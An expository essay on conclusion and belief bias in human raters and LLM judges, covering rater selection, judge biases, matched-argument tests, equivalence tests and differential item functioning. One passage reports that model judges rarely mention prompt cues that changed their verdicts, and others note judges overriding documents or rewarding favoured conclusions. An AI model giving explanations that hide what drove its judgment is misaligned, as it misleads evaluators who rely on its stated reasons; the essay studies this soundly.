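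However likely the conclusion is, the formula's result never rises above *s*. Prior belief can therefore be a reason to mark an argument down, but not to rate a bad argument higher than its steps deserve. The formula doesn't justify the students in Plymouth who accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They had to judge whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and a conclusion can be true without following from them.

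The defence also depends on what the score is for. Someone deciding whether to believe the conclusion should use all the available evidence, including prior belief, but someone who wants to know how well a system reasons already has the raters' opinion of the conclusion or can ask for it separately. If a rater gives an argument a low mark because its conclusion seems unlikely, and a reader then takes that mark as further evidence against the conclusion, the same belief is counted twice. If ten raters share that belief, their marks may look like ten independent reasons to doubt the conclusion.

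The defence mostly fails on contested values. For example, two raters might both think, judging by the steps alone, that an argument for assisted dying has an 80% chance of being sound. If one is 90% confident that the law should allow assisted dying and the other is 90% confident that it shouldn't, correctly accounting for those views changes the first rater's estimate to 78% and the second's to 29%. More evidence should eventually bring the raters together on a question of fact, but it may never do so when they disagree because of their values. The average score then depends on which raters the evaluator hired.

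A moral realist, who thinks that moral questions have true answers, could reply that some moral beliefs are as secure as any factual ones, so any argument that cruelty for fun is fine surely has a flaw. That is fair for conclusions people share. But when informed people disagree about a question, a realist has reason to be less confident in their own answer. A rater who moved to 50% would give both sides the same 67%, and the conclusion effect would vanish. Some philosophers deny that disagreement should make someone less confident in a well-considered belief, but they would still have to explain why a test of reasoning should adopt their belief and not their opponents'.

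### Choosing and instructing raters

Raters can keep the useful part of the Bayesian argument by looking harder for a flaw when a conclusion surprises them and deducting points only for a flaw they can name. They also need to look equally hard at answers whose conclusions they agree with. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept such conclusions uncritically and check the logic only when they disagree. An evaluator can counter this by asking raters for the most serious weakness of every answer, including the good ones.

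Evaluators should tell raters plainly to set aside their own opinion of the conclusion. Judging by the Plymouth results, raters will also need specific criteria and some practice on matched arguments. Evaluators can add a separate box for whether raters agree with the conclusion, so that they have somewhere other than the quality score to express their opinion. Aharoni and colleagues were right to ask about agreement separately, but they made the mistake of averaging it into the quality score.

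Evaluators should also record each rater's views on the topic before rating starts. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgment even when it came without an argument. Raters who report their views only after reading twenty AI answers may partly be reporting views they picked up from those answers.

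Hiding who wrote an answer is easy and worthwhile. When Meincke and colleagues labelled the two sources of advice, 53.2% of choices went to Appiah, compared with 46.3% when they did not. Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was. (Some of them may have reasoned the other way round, and guessed that an answer they disliked came from a machine.)

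The conclusion is harder to hide. Lambell, Evans and Handley recall in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* that the Plymouth students who mentioned the conclusion first when explaining their thinking were more influenced by belief, while those who began with the premises reasoned better. This is only a correlation, but it suggests showing raters the reasons first. They could score the truth and clarity of each reason, then see the conclusion and score how well the reasons support it. If they can then revise their earlier scores, and the evaluator keeps both versions, the difference shows how much seeing the conclusion changed their scores. The method works badly for essays that state their conclusion in the first line or reveal it through their choice of reasons.

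Experts bring useful knowledge to a panel, but they don't make it neutral. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks. A panel of experts therefore needs the same balance of views as any other.

Recruiting raters from each side is a safer way to get that balance than asking raters to judge as the other side would. Pandita and colleagues tried the second approach with offensive comments and found that people were worst at predicting their political opponents' judgments. Independents predicted Republicans' judgments better than Democrats did, and Democrats' judgments better than Republicans did.

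Balance matters because a lopsided panel biases the score towards its majority's views. Suppose every rater gives one extra point to answers they agree with. If eight out of ten raters are on the same side, that side's answers gain 0.6 points on average relative to the other's. With five on each side, the advantage is zero. But equal numbers cancel the effect only if both sides are equally biased. If one side adds a full point and the other adds half a point, a balanced panel still favours the first side by 0.25 points. The evaluator therefore has to measure the conclusion effect separately for each side.

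The number of raters needed depends on how much they vary. The table shows how many are needed from each side for a 95% confidence interval of a given width. It assumes that the random error in each mark has a standard deviation of 1.5 points out of 10, and that the conclusion effect varies between raters on the same side with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Matched pairs each rater marks | Raters per side for ±0.5 points | Raters per side for ±0.25 points |
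|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 339 |
| 5 | 30 | 117 |
| 20 | 19 | 76 |

Extra pairs soon stop helping, because they can't make up for differences between people. Even with unlimited pairs, the evaluator would need 16 raters per side for the wider interval. These numbers are for a test of the panel, which an evaluator might run once per topic. Everyday scoring can use fewer people, but every contested answer should have at least two raters from each side. With only one, a low mark could reflect either a real difference in values or the rater's mood, which is how the same "Hello" got both a 10 and a 100.

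## Testing model judges

Few evaluators can recruit and test dozens of human raters for every contested topic, so many use a model judge instead. Researchers can show a model judge thousands of arguments, change only the conclusion, and see how the scores change. This makes a model's leanings easier to measure than a person's, though not necessarily weaker.

### How a model judge works

The evaluator writes a prompt containing the question, the answer or answers to be judged, the marking instructions and the format for the verdict. The judge either gives a single answer a number (pointwise scoring) or picks the better of two answers (pairwise scoring). A program then extracts the verdict from the judge's text.

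*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in political conflicts, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as its judge, with a fairly elaborate prompt. The judge scored each pair of answers from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of bias. It had to support each score with quotations from both answers, name the country that any inconsistency favoured, and note refusals. The researchers tested no Anthropic models, so the judge never scored an answer from its own family.

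A prompt like this doesn't remove the judge's own views. A language model picks up beliefs from the text it learns from, and developers then use post-training to give it values, such as honesty and opposition to racial prejudice. They have good reason to, because most people want a chatbot that behaves decently. But the model still has those values when an evaluator uses it to mark essays.

*MillStone* (2025) asked nine models for their stance on controversial issues. The models were nearly unanimous on 26 of the issues, about a quarter, and disagreed on many others. For example, Llama 3.1 8B strongly supported American drone strikes and fighting in ice hockey, while Grok 3 mini strongly opposed both. Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a side, but it stopped refusing once the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. Since a judge's prompt nearly always includes arguments, a model that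 declines to give opinions in conversation may still act on its opinions as a judge.

A political questionnaire is a poor guide to how a model judge will lean. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions and had models vote on real Swiss referendums. The models looked left-wing on the questionnaire but voted most like the centrist parties. Two of them voted no on 83–94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A judge with that tendency might favour any essay that defends the status quo, and a test that compared only left-wing and right-wing essays would miss this bias.

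### Biases unrelated to the conclusion

Model judges also have biases that don't depend on the answer's conclusion. The table draws on the summaries in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) and in Tapwal, Kumar and Maple's *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026).

| Bias | What earns extra credit |
|---|---|
| Position | A particular place in the prompt, such as first |
| Length | More words, to a greater extent than with human raters |
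| Self-preference | Text that the judge itself wrote |
| Bandwagon | A note that most people prefer the answer |
| Authority | References, including fake ones |
| Formatting | Elaborate layout |
| Confidence | Wording that expresses no doubt |

A matched-argument test controls for several of these biases, but self-preference is harder to separate from a conclusion effect because text a model wrote tends to reflect both its values and its style.

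The list is probably incomplete. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a large model to rewrite wrong answers so that they appealed to a suspected bias but stayed wrong. The paper counted the bias as real if a judge then made more mistakes, and it found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges. This is a weak criterion, since chance alone would raise the error rate about half the time. But on a harder test built with the same method, four out of five strong models did no better than guessing.

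Asking a judge to choose between two answers can make a slight preference look very large. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026) tested a judge on answers that were equally correct but differed in how confident they sounded. An apparent bias in the judge's scores for individual answers largely disappeared after the researchers fixed faulty prompts. But the judge still picked the more confident answer in 1,276 of 1,280 cases when it had to choose between two.

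The same thing could happen with conclusions. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points out of 10 to essays it agrees with, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1. Given two equally good essays for opposite conclusions, it will choose the one it agrees with about 98% of the time. A pairwise test is therefore a good way to find out which side a judge favours, but a lopsided result doesn't mean the bias is large in points.

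### Claims that differ by one word

Zahraei and colleagues tested whether judges give credit for conclusions. They asked 15 models to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, the persuasiveness of arguments from a collection of 27,756.

Some of the arguments are only one sentence long. One judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 point, and gave the same sentence with "cannot" 6 points. It praised the second sentence for its "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although the sentence cites no evidence. Human raters gave both sentences 1 point, which is reasonable because neither gives a reason for its claim.

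Every model scored the negation of a harmful claim higher than the claim itself. The average gap ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The gap reached 3.4 points for misinformation, or 57% of the scale's range. Judges could give 6 or 7 points to a bare assertion that matched their training and 1 or 2 to a well-written argument against it.

The human baseline may make people look slightly less biased than they are. Bare assertions are easy to mark because they contain no argument to assess. When the students in Plymouth had real arguments to check, believable conclusions swayed them too, so human raters might also have shown a gap on longer texts.

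Zahraei and colleagues did test the judges on longer texts, using 100 harmful stereotypes and 100 pieces of misinformation. In one test, judges marked well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. In another, they scored matched debate speeches. A third test gave them an authoritative document that supported a claim and measured how often they relied on their training instead of the document. The table shows results for four of the judges. The first three columns show gaps in points on harmful claims, and the last shows how often judges overrode the document on misinformation.

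| Judge | One-sentence claims | Essays | Debates | Document overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |

The four judges look almost equally biased on one-sentence claims, but on essays Gemma's gap is 14 times as large as Llama's. Perhaps some models rely on the conclusion only when they have nothing else to mark, while others do so even when they have a whole essay to assess. Llama also overrode the document nearly as often as Gemma did. (Overriding a document isn't always a fault, since a fact-checker should doubt one that says bleach cures COVID-19.) Because a judge that does well on one task can do badly on another, an evaluator who needs a judge for essays has to test it on essays.

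### Instructions and training stages

Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts to keep a judge's own views from affecting its ratings, including one that asked the judge to rate the rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed. None removed the bias on harmful claims or misinformation, and an explicit instruction to judge independently made it worse in 35–43% of conditions. If that instruction had no effect, the bias would look worse about half the time by chance, so the instruction may have helped slightly in most conditions.

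The judges often gave high scores to arguments that they described as lacking evidence. Zahraei and colleagues read the explanations that eight models gave for scoring a bare assertion at 5 or more. In 1% of these cases, the judge cited specific studies that the text didn't mention, and in 11% it referred vaguely to experts or a consensus. In the other 88%, it acknowledged that evidence was missing. For example, one judge gave 6 points to the claim that nobody can tell people's sexual orientation from how they look or act, and wrote: "Although it lacks supporting evidence or elaboration, its straightforwardness makes it persuasive."

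To find out when the bias develops, Zahraei and colleagues tested Tulu-3, an open model with published versions from three stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In the last stage, it receives rewards for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The ranges below cover the four prompts.

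| After this stage | Gap on harmful claims | Gap on misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.76–1.99 | 2.40–2.44 |
| DPO | 2.34–2.44 | 3.07–3.41 |
| Checkable rewards | 2.38–2.48 | 2.97–3.42 |

The gap was already large after the first stage, grew during DPO and then stayed about the same. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the training data, not the optimisation method, because it persists through all three stages. This doesn't quite follow, because the move from fine-tuning to DPO changes the data and the method together, so either could have widened the gap. The table also starts after fine-tuning, when the model had already been trained on a great deal of text saying that vaccines don't cause autism, which probably explains some of the gap. Testing the model before any post-training would show how much.

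### Whether the judges are recognising the truth

The judges still scored true claims higher than false ones when the prompt asked only about rhetoric, and the human raters gave bare assertions the lowest mark whether they were true or false. Both findings count against one possible explanation of the judges' scores, which is that true claims are more persuasive. If "persuasive" means likely to convince an ordinary reader, "Vaccines do not cause autism" deserves a higher score than its opposite because most readers already believe it.

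The Bayesian argument that raters can reasonably distrust surprising conclusions could justify part of the penalty for a well-written essay with a false conclusion, but it doesn't justify the high marks for bare assertions.

The best evidence that judges aren't just recognising the truth comes from an experiment about a fictional person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. Zahraei and colleagues trained one copy of OLMo-3-7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticising him, then had each rate claims about him. After training on praise, ratings of positive assertions rose by about 1.2 points on average, and ratings of detailed arguments against him fell by about 1.1. After training on criticism, ratings of negative assertions rose by 1.3 points and ratings of positive ones fell by 1.7.

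The individual examples show larger changes than the averages, but they are less reliable. "Soriel Anvik is smart" went from 1 to 6 after the praise, and "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" went from 7 to 1 after the criticism. So before training, the model had scored two simple compliments to a man it had no information about at opposite ends of the scale. The prompts may have differed, but a judge this inconsistent can produce a few changes that large by chance.

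The training was also unusually heavy, with 40 passes through the praise and up to 500 through the criticism. The documents also gave the model evidence about Anvik. Someone who had read a thousand articles praising him would sensibly believe that he is smart, though they should still see that "Soriel Anvik is smart" is not an argument. The experiment shows that the judge gives credit for whatever it believes, true or not. It is weaker evidence that the judge gives credit for what it values, because "smart" and "criminal" are largely factual descriptions. A better test of values would train a model to approve of an invented policy without changing its beliefs about what the policy does.

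### Evidence on contested values

Most of this evidence concerns settled or shared conclusions. Subjective claims are the largest of the three groups in the collection, but the headline results and the essay, debate and document tests come from the other two, misinformation and harmful claims. The results are good evidence that judges mark down conclusions they judge false or harmful, but they don't show whether the same judges would take 3 points off an essay against assisted dying.

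Neither facts nor a shared norm can explain some of the differences that Zahraei and colleagues found. In a separate set of 2,947 pairs, they changed only the group in the sentence. Gemma-2-9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" 7 points and the same sentence about white people 1, commenting that it "perpetuates racism". GPT-4o mini refused to answer whether atheists or Jews are more moral, but when rating single sentences for persuasiveness, it gave "Atheists are moral" 5, "Muslims are moral" 3 and "Jews are moral" 2. These are only examples, but they suggest that a judge's scores can reflect attitudes that are absent from its answers to direct questions.

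The researchers suspect that safety training contributes to these differences. In WildGuardMix, a dataset for teaching models what to refuse, they counted 157 claims of white superiority and none of Black superiority. In a second dataset, WildJailbreak, the counts were 42 and zero. A model trained on such data could learn to treat any positive statement about white people as suspicious. This is plausible, but the evidence is that the datasets and the ratings show a similar imbalance. Retraining a model on a balanced version of the data and testing it again would give stronger evidence.

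*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a study of AI debates on subjective questions, reports that the judge's prior beliefs mattered. It does not establish how much those beliefs affect the verdict when the judge is supposed to assess specific qualities of the arguments, which is what evaluators most need to know.

The calibration test in *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges with different political leanings. On average, they placed a left-leaning answer at +50.1, a right-leaning one at −62.3, and a balanced one at +15.5, although a balanced answer should be near zero. The scale describes an answer's political position, so −62.3 is not a bad mark, although the researchers comment that the judges strongly penalise right-wing answers. The balanced answer's score is better evidence that the judges' centre is skewed, but the test used only one such answer, which may itself have leaned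 left.

### Tests of newer judges

One result suggests that larger and newer models can still have this problem. Many of the judges that Zahraei and colleagues tested are small or date from 2024, but DeepSeek V3.2, which is much larger and newer than most of the others, had a gap of 2.51 points on harmful claims, close to the highest in the group.

The Opus 4.5 judge in *Poli-Bias* did better on a different test. Its scores changed only slightly when the researchers hid the names of the countries, and a second judge from another developer ranked the models in much the same way. This suggests that country names didn't bias the judge much, but it was checking two answers for inconsistency, which gives a judge less opportunity to reward a particular conclusion than marking an essay does.

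Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, also used Opus 4.5 to judge philosophical counterexamples. For example, a professional poker player who hates every hand is a counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. In a set of 60 counterexamples, Opus accepted 60%, while five raters with philosophical training accepted 32% on average. In 96 of the 108 cases where Opus and a rater disagreed, Opus accepted the counterexample and the rater rejected it.

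Leniency alone doesn't favour a particular conclusion. Opus had written all 60 of these counterexamples, so some of its leniency may be self-preference. It also sometimes settled disputed questions by appeal to authority. For example, most raters denied that children's make-believe without rules is a game, but Opus classed it as one and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists. Opus agreed with the human majority about which counterexamples were good roughly as well as the humans agreed with one another.

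Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 frontier models play jurors with assigned political outlooks in controversial criminal cases. Across 432,000 decisions, a juror's ideology strongly affected how severe the verdict was. Because the prompts assigned the ideologies, the experiment doesn't show which one models apply when none is assigned.

None of these studies measured how many points apart a frontier judge scores equally good arguments for opposite sides of a contested question. The check on MoReBench's judge came closest, but it assigned conclusions at random, which could have hidden a bias. Without such a test, nobody can say whether a current frontier judge's essay gap is closer to Gemma's or Llama's.

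### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Evaluators often defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with people or with other judges. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two judges choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Agreement on 80% of pairs is therefore only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Norman (2026) analyzed about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and found that correcting for chance agreement lowered their agreement scores on one popular benchmark by 33 to 41 percentage points.

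Even when a model judge really agrees with people, it may share their mistakes. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), the best of 12 openly available judges matched human performance at comparing arguments. But if the human raters favoured arguments for their own side, a judge that copied them perfectly would do so too.

Agreement between models has the same limitation, as a study of human-rights law illustrates. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had GPT-5.4 analyse recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three frontier models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then marked its reasoning against the court's. They scored how comprehensive its analysis was at each of four legal steps, on a scale of 1 to 5.

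The models agreed with each other more than the students did (0.41 versus 0.09 out of 1, after correction for chance). But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 for Claude to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges are reliable but not valid, because they share a scoring pattern of their own.

The students' average is a poor yardstick, however. They gave mostly 4s and 5s and were within a point of each other 87% of the time, which left little room to agree more than chance predicts. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's marks, the average of three has a reliability of about

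3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23.

Even a judge that measured the quality perfectly would then correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5's correlation was about two thirds of this maximum, and Claude's was about a third. The models and students also ranked the three prompts for GPT-5.4 in the same order. So the judges may be more valid than the raw correlations suggest, but we can't conclude this from their agreement with one another.

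The students' marks allow a small test for a conclusion effect. GPT-5.4 also predicted whether the court would find a violation, and the students had the judgment in front of them when they marked GPT-5.4's reasoning. Their average mark was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong, so they apparently gave little or no credit for reaching the court's conclusion. Evaluators could make the same comparison with the three model judges' scores.

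Adding more model judges doesn't correct a bias they all share. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a set of model judges preferred stories from newer "reasoning" models over stories from older ones in 98.3% of 60 pairs, while human readers gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes. Part of this gap comes from counting pairs rather than votes, since a small but consistent preference can win every pair. But for one family of models, the judges preferred the reasoning model in 95% of pairs, while most human votes went to the older model. The researchers had tuned these judges to match human ratings of earlier stories, but that didn't prevent the error.

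### Same observations, different winners

Judges can also prefer different answers while largely agreeing on the answers' attributes. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. In the main comparison, which excluded two judges with severe position bias, when two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on which answer had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time.

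In one pair, the answers were home-workout plans. All 19 judges found plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found plan A more insightful. But 8 judges preferred one plan overall and 11 preferred the other.

To find out what mattered to each judge, Cao and colleagues calculated the weights that best predicted its overall choices from its judgments of individual attributes. Each judge's weights were stable across different parts of the data but differed considerably from those of other judges. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Refitting the weights to match a chosen set of reference judgments raised average agreement with those judgments from 66.5% to 72.0%. Higher agreement means that the judge is closer to the people or models that supplied the reference,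 whose own priorities may be open to dispute.

Choosing a judge therefore also means choosing how much each quality counts. Two graders can weigh qualities differently even when they apply the same written criteria. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, two grader models disagreed about some pairs of answers on political topics. Claude more often marked a pair as uneven when one side got better evidence or a clearer presentation, even if both got a helpful answer. Neither grader was necessarily favouring the left or the right.

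Agreement on correctness was well below the average of 85.9%. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. A judge's own position on a conclusion could affect its ratings of correctness most easily, because a judge that endorses a conclusion will tend to rate it as accurate. Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and judges may instead disagree about correctness because facts are hard to check. Still, an evaluator who replaces an overall score with separate ones should examine the correctness score most closely.

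### Whether reasoning first makes judges fairer

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This might help a judge, since it forces the model to look at the argument before giving a mark.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found that reasoning does help small models judge. They tested three sizes of Qwen 3 with reasoning switched on and off. For the largest, which has 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points and used less than twice as much computation. It also made verdicts more stable. With reasoning on, 91% of verdicts stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, up from 83% with it off. When they made a wrong answer longer, consistency was 83% with reasoning, up from 74% without it.

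Safety questions were an exception. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 87.7% on them with reasoning, but 95.3% with a written rubric and no reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety is a matter of policy, and the rubric contains the policy. This probably applies to values more generally. Thinking longer can help a judge find an error in a proof, but it can't reveal which norm the evaluator wants to apply. If the prompt doesn't include that norm, the judge has to use its own.

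Zahraei and colleagues found that asking for explicit reasoning increased the conclusion effect in 40% of conditions. In the worst case, OLMo-3's gap between debaters grew from 0.36 to 2.86 points. The explanations referred to the facts instead of the structure of the speeches, so the extra thinking gave the judge more opportunity to consider whether it agreed.

These results are compatible. Jayarao and colleagues mostly tested distractions that a careful judge can recognise as irrelevant, such as a sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter. But the truth of a conclusion looks relevant, so a judge that thinks harder may give it more weight.

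The benefit of reasoning also seems to shrink as models improve. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, tested judges on 2,904 records of AI coding sessions that contained problems such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. Reasoning substantially improved small and mid-sized judges but not frontier ones. However, a rubric could describe these failures, so the result may not carry over to contested arguments.

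A judge's written reasoning is also an unreliable check for bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant cues to the prompt and looked for them in the judges' explanations. The judges rarely mentioned a cue, even when it had changed the verdict. Cues affected verdicts on creative writing more than those on factual answers, but judges mentioned them less often for creative writing. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini mentioned the cues less often than the openly available models did, but were no less biased. A judge may therefore give a sensible explanation for a low mark that was partly due to the answer's conclusion.

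The order of the steps may matter more than the amount of reasoning. Tapwal and colleagues had judges compare summaries with true, false or meaningless labels about their source. When a judge was asked to reason through a list of criteria, it could still adjust its reasons to fit the label. In their alternative, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, and could not change them afterwards. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone. This made both the rankings and the explanations much less sensitive to the labels.

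The procedure resembles showing human raters the reasons before the conclusion, and it could be adapted for essays. An evaluator can always hide a label, but the judge has to know an essay's conclusion to say whether the reasons support it. A judge biased against the conclusion could also write unfairly negative notes in the first step, and keeping those notes unchanged would preserve the bias.

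## Measuring the effect and correcting scores

An evaluator who suspects that a judge favours a conclusion needs to know how many points the judge adds for it. A tenth of a point rarely matters, but two points can reorder most rankings. A matched-argument test measures this effect, and if it includes both weak and strong arguments, it also shows whether the effect depends on the quality of the argument.

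### A two-by-two test

Researchers write equally strong arguments for and against a proposal. They then weaken a copy of each in the same way, for instance by removing the evidence for its main premise, and have the judge score all four kinds of argument. The scores below are invented.

| | Judge shares the conclusion | Judge rejects the conclusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 6.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
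| Weak argument | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Difference | 2.2 | 2.6 | |

The conclusion effect is the average of 1.2 and 1.6, or 1.4 points. The quality effect is the average of 2.2 and 2.6, or 2.4 points. Agreeing with this judge therefore raises a score more than half as much as arguing well does.

The two effects also interact. Agreement adds 0.4 points less to a strong argument than to a weak one, much as the students in Plymouth were swayed more by believable conclusions when the logic was bad. One equation reproduces all four scores:

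score = 2.4 + 2.6 × strong + 1.6 × agrees − 0.4 × strong × agrees

Here "strong" and "agrees" are each 1 if true and 0 if not. A small interaction like this one needs careful reading because a point may not mean the same thing across the scale. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe a marker for whom moving from 5 to 6 crosses an important threshold, while 9 to 10 is a small improvement. They recommend a model that estimates the spacing between scores instead of assuming it is equal.

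Now suppose the same judge marks 100 answers from each of two invented systems, A and B.

| Type of answer | Score | Answers from A | Answers from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, agrees with the judge | 6.2 | 40 | 21 |
| Strong, disagrees | 5.0 | 10 | 49 |
| Weak, agrees | 4.0 | 40 | 9 |
| Weak, disagrees | 2.4 | 10 | 21 |

B argues well 70 times and A 50, but A's average score is 4.82 and B's is 4.62. To correct the scores, the evaluator can subtract 0.7 points, half the conclusion effect, from every answer that agrees with the judge and add 0.7 to every answer that doesn't. A then averages 4.40 and B 4.90, so the ranking reverses.

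The correction leaves B's score 0.02 points too high, because most of B's dissenting answers are strong and had lost only 1.2 points, not 1.4. Correcting each answer exactly would require knowing which answers are strong, which is what the judge was supposed to determine.

### Sample size

The number of matched pairs needed depends on how much the difference between the two scores varies from pair to pair. If that difference has a standard deviation of 2 points, an evaluator needs about 20 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.4 points at the usual 5% level. Detecting an effect of 0.5 points takes about 130 pairs, and detecting one of 0.2 points takes about 790.

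Marking the same pairs again is a poor substitute for writing new ones. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 model judges mark student essays at least three times. Nine judges met the study's standard for consistency with a single marking, and the other three needed two. Further repeats made the scores more stable but no more accurate.

Even a strongly biased judge can pass a test that uses too few pairs. Suppose 20 pairs give an average difference of 0.6 points, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20). An evaluator might report that the judge showed no bias. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 1.54, so the data are compatible with both a neutral judge and the judge in the table. The MoReBench comparison of essays for opposite conclusions had the same weakness.

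### Testing for neutrality

An equivalence test requires anyone who claims the judge is neutral to provide evidence for it. Before looking at the data, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest effect too small to matter. The evaluator then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the effect is at or above the margin and that it is at or below minus the margin. Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus the margin and the margin.

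The margin should depend on how people will use the scores. If A agrees with the judge 80% of the time and B 30% of the time, a conclusion effect of *b* creates a false gap of 0.5*b* between their scores. An evaluator who ignores gaps below 0.15 points can therefore accept an effect of up to 0.3. The table shows how to read four possible results with that margin.

| 90% interval for the effect | Conclusion |
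|---|---|
| −0.10 to 0.20 | Small enough to ignore |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Probably real, but small enough to ignore |
| −0.17 to 1.37 | Inconclusive |
| 0.90 to 1.90 | Too large to ignore |

The third row is the test with 20 pairs. If the true effect were zero, the evaluator would need about 380 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect lies within the margin.

Sunkavalli's study tested whether a model's agreement with human markers stayed the same when its developer released a new version. Changes within a margin of 0.02 counted as negligible, on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The result for the step from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 was inconclusive. The 90% interval for the change ran from −0.013 to 0.030, which includes zero, so an ordinary test would have found no change. But the interval also extends past the margin, so agreement could have improved by more than a negligible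 amount.

Dubois and colleagues describe a Bayesian version, in which the evaluator checks whether the interval of plausible values lies inside a "region of practical equivalence". They mention a common default of a tenth of a standard deviation either way. A margin worked out for the particular comparison is better, because a default can't account for how far apart the systems' conclusions are.

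### Differential item functioning

Matched pairs can be used to test a judge but not an answer key, because a test scored with a key has no written arguments to mark. Psychologists instead look for differential item functioning, the method used in Han's study of the Defining Issues Test. They match test-takers from two groups on ability, usually by total score, and then compare the groups on each question.

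Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, review the main ways of doing this. The oldest, the Mantel-Haenszel method, makes a small table of right and wrong answers at each level of ability and combines the tables into one odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ (*R*₁*W*₂ / *N*) / Σ (*W*₁*R*₂ / *N*)

*R*₁ and *W*₁ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the first group at that level, *R*₂ and *W*₂ are the numbers in the second group, and *N* is the total. Suppose each group has 100 people at each of two levels. At the lower level, 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second get the question right. At the higher level, 80 and 64 do. The odds ratio is 2.25, so the first group's odds of success are more than twice those of equally able people in the second. By the usual thresholds, a ratio below 1.53 is negligible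 and one of 1.89 or more is large. These thresholds are needed because even a trivial difference is statistically significant in a big enough sample.

A logistic regression can also show whether the advantage changes with ability:

log odds of a right answer = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × ability + *β*₂ × group + *β*₃ × ability × group

If *β*₃ is zero, *β*₂ gives the advantage at every level of ability. Otherwise, the question may favour one group among weak test-takers and the other among strong ones.

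A large difference shows that something other than the matched ability affects the answers, but it may not be values. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that, on average, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school maths problems, behaved differently in other languages than in English. Political views are unlikely to explain differences on such questions. A reviewer therefore has to read each flagged question and decide what caused the difference. Cichrová and colleagues point out that the question can stay if the extra quality it measures belongs in the test.

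The results also depend on how the analyst matches the groups. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. After matching the models on overall score, they found differences on 13 of 398 questions. Only one difference remained when they matched the models separately within each of three types of request: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests for copyrighted material.

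The overall score may have mixed several behaviours, so models with the same total may have behaved differently. But the narrower scores came from the same questions being tested, so they could also have absorbed real differences between the developers. Stewart and colleagues accept both possibilities. Their groups were small, and two models did the scoring, so the data include any bias those models have.

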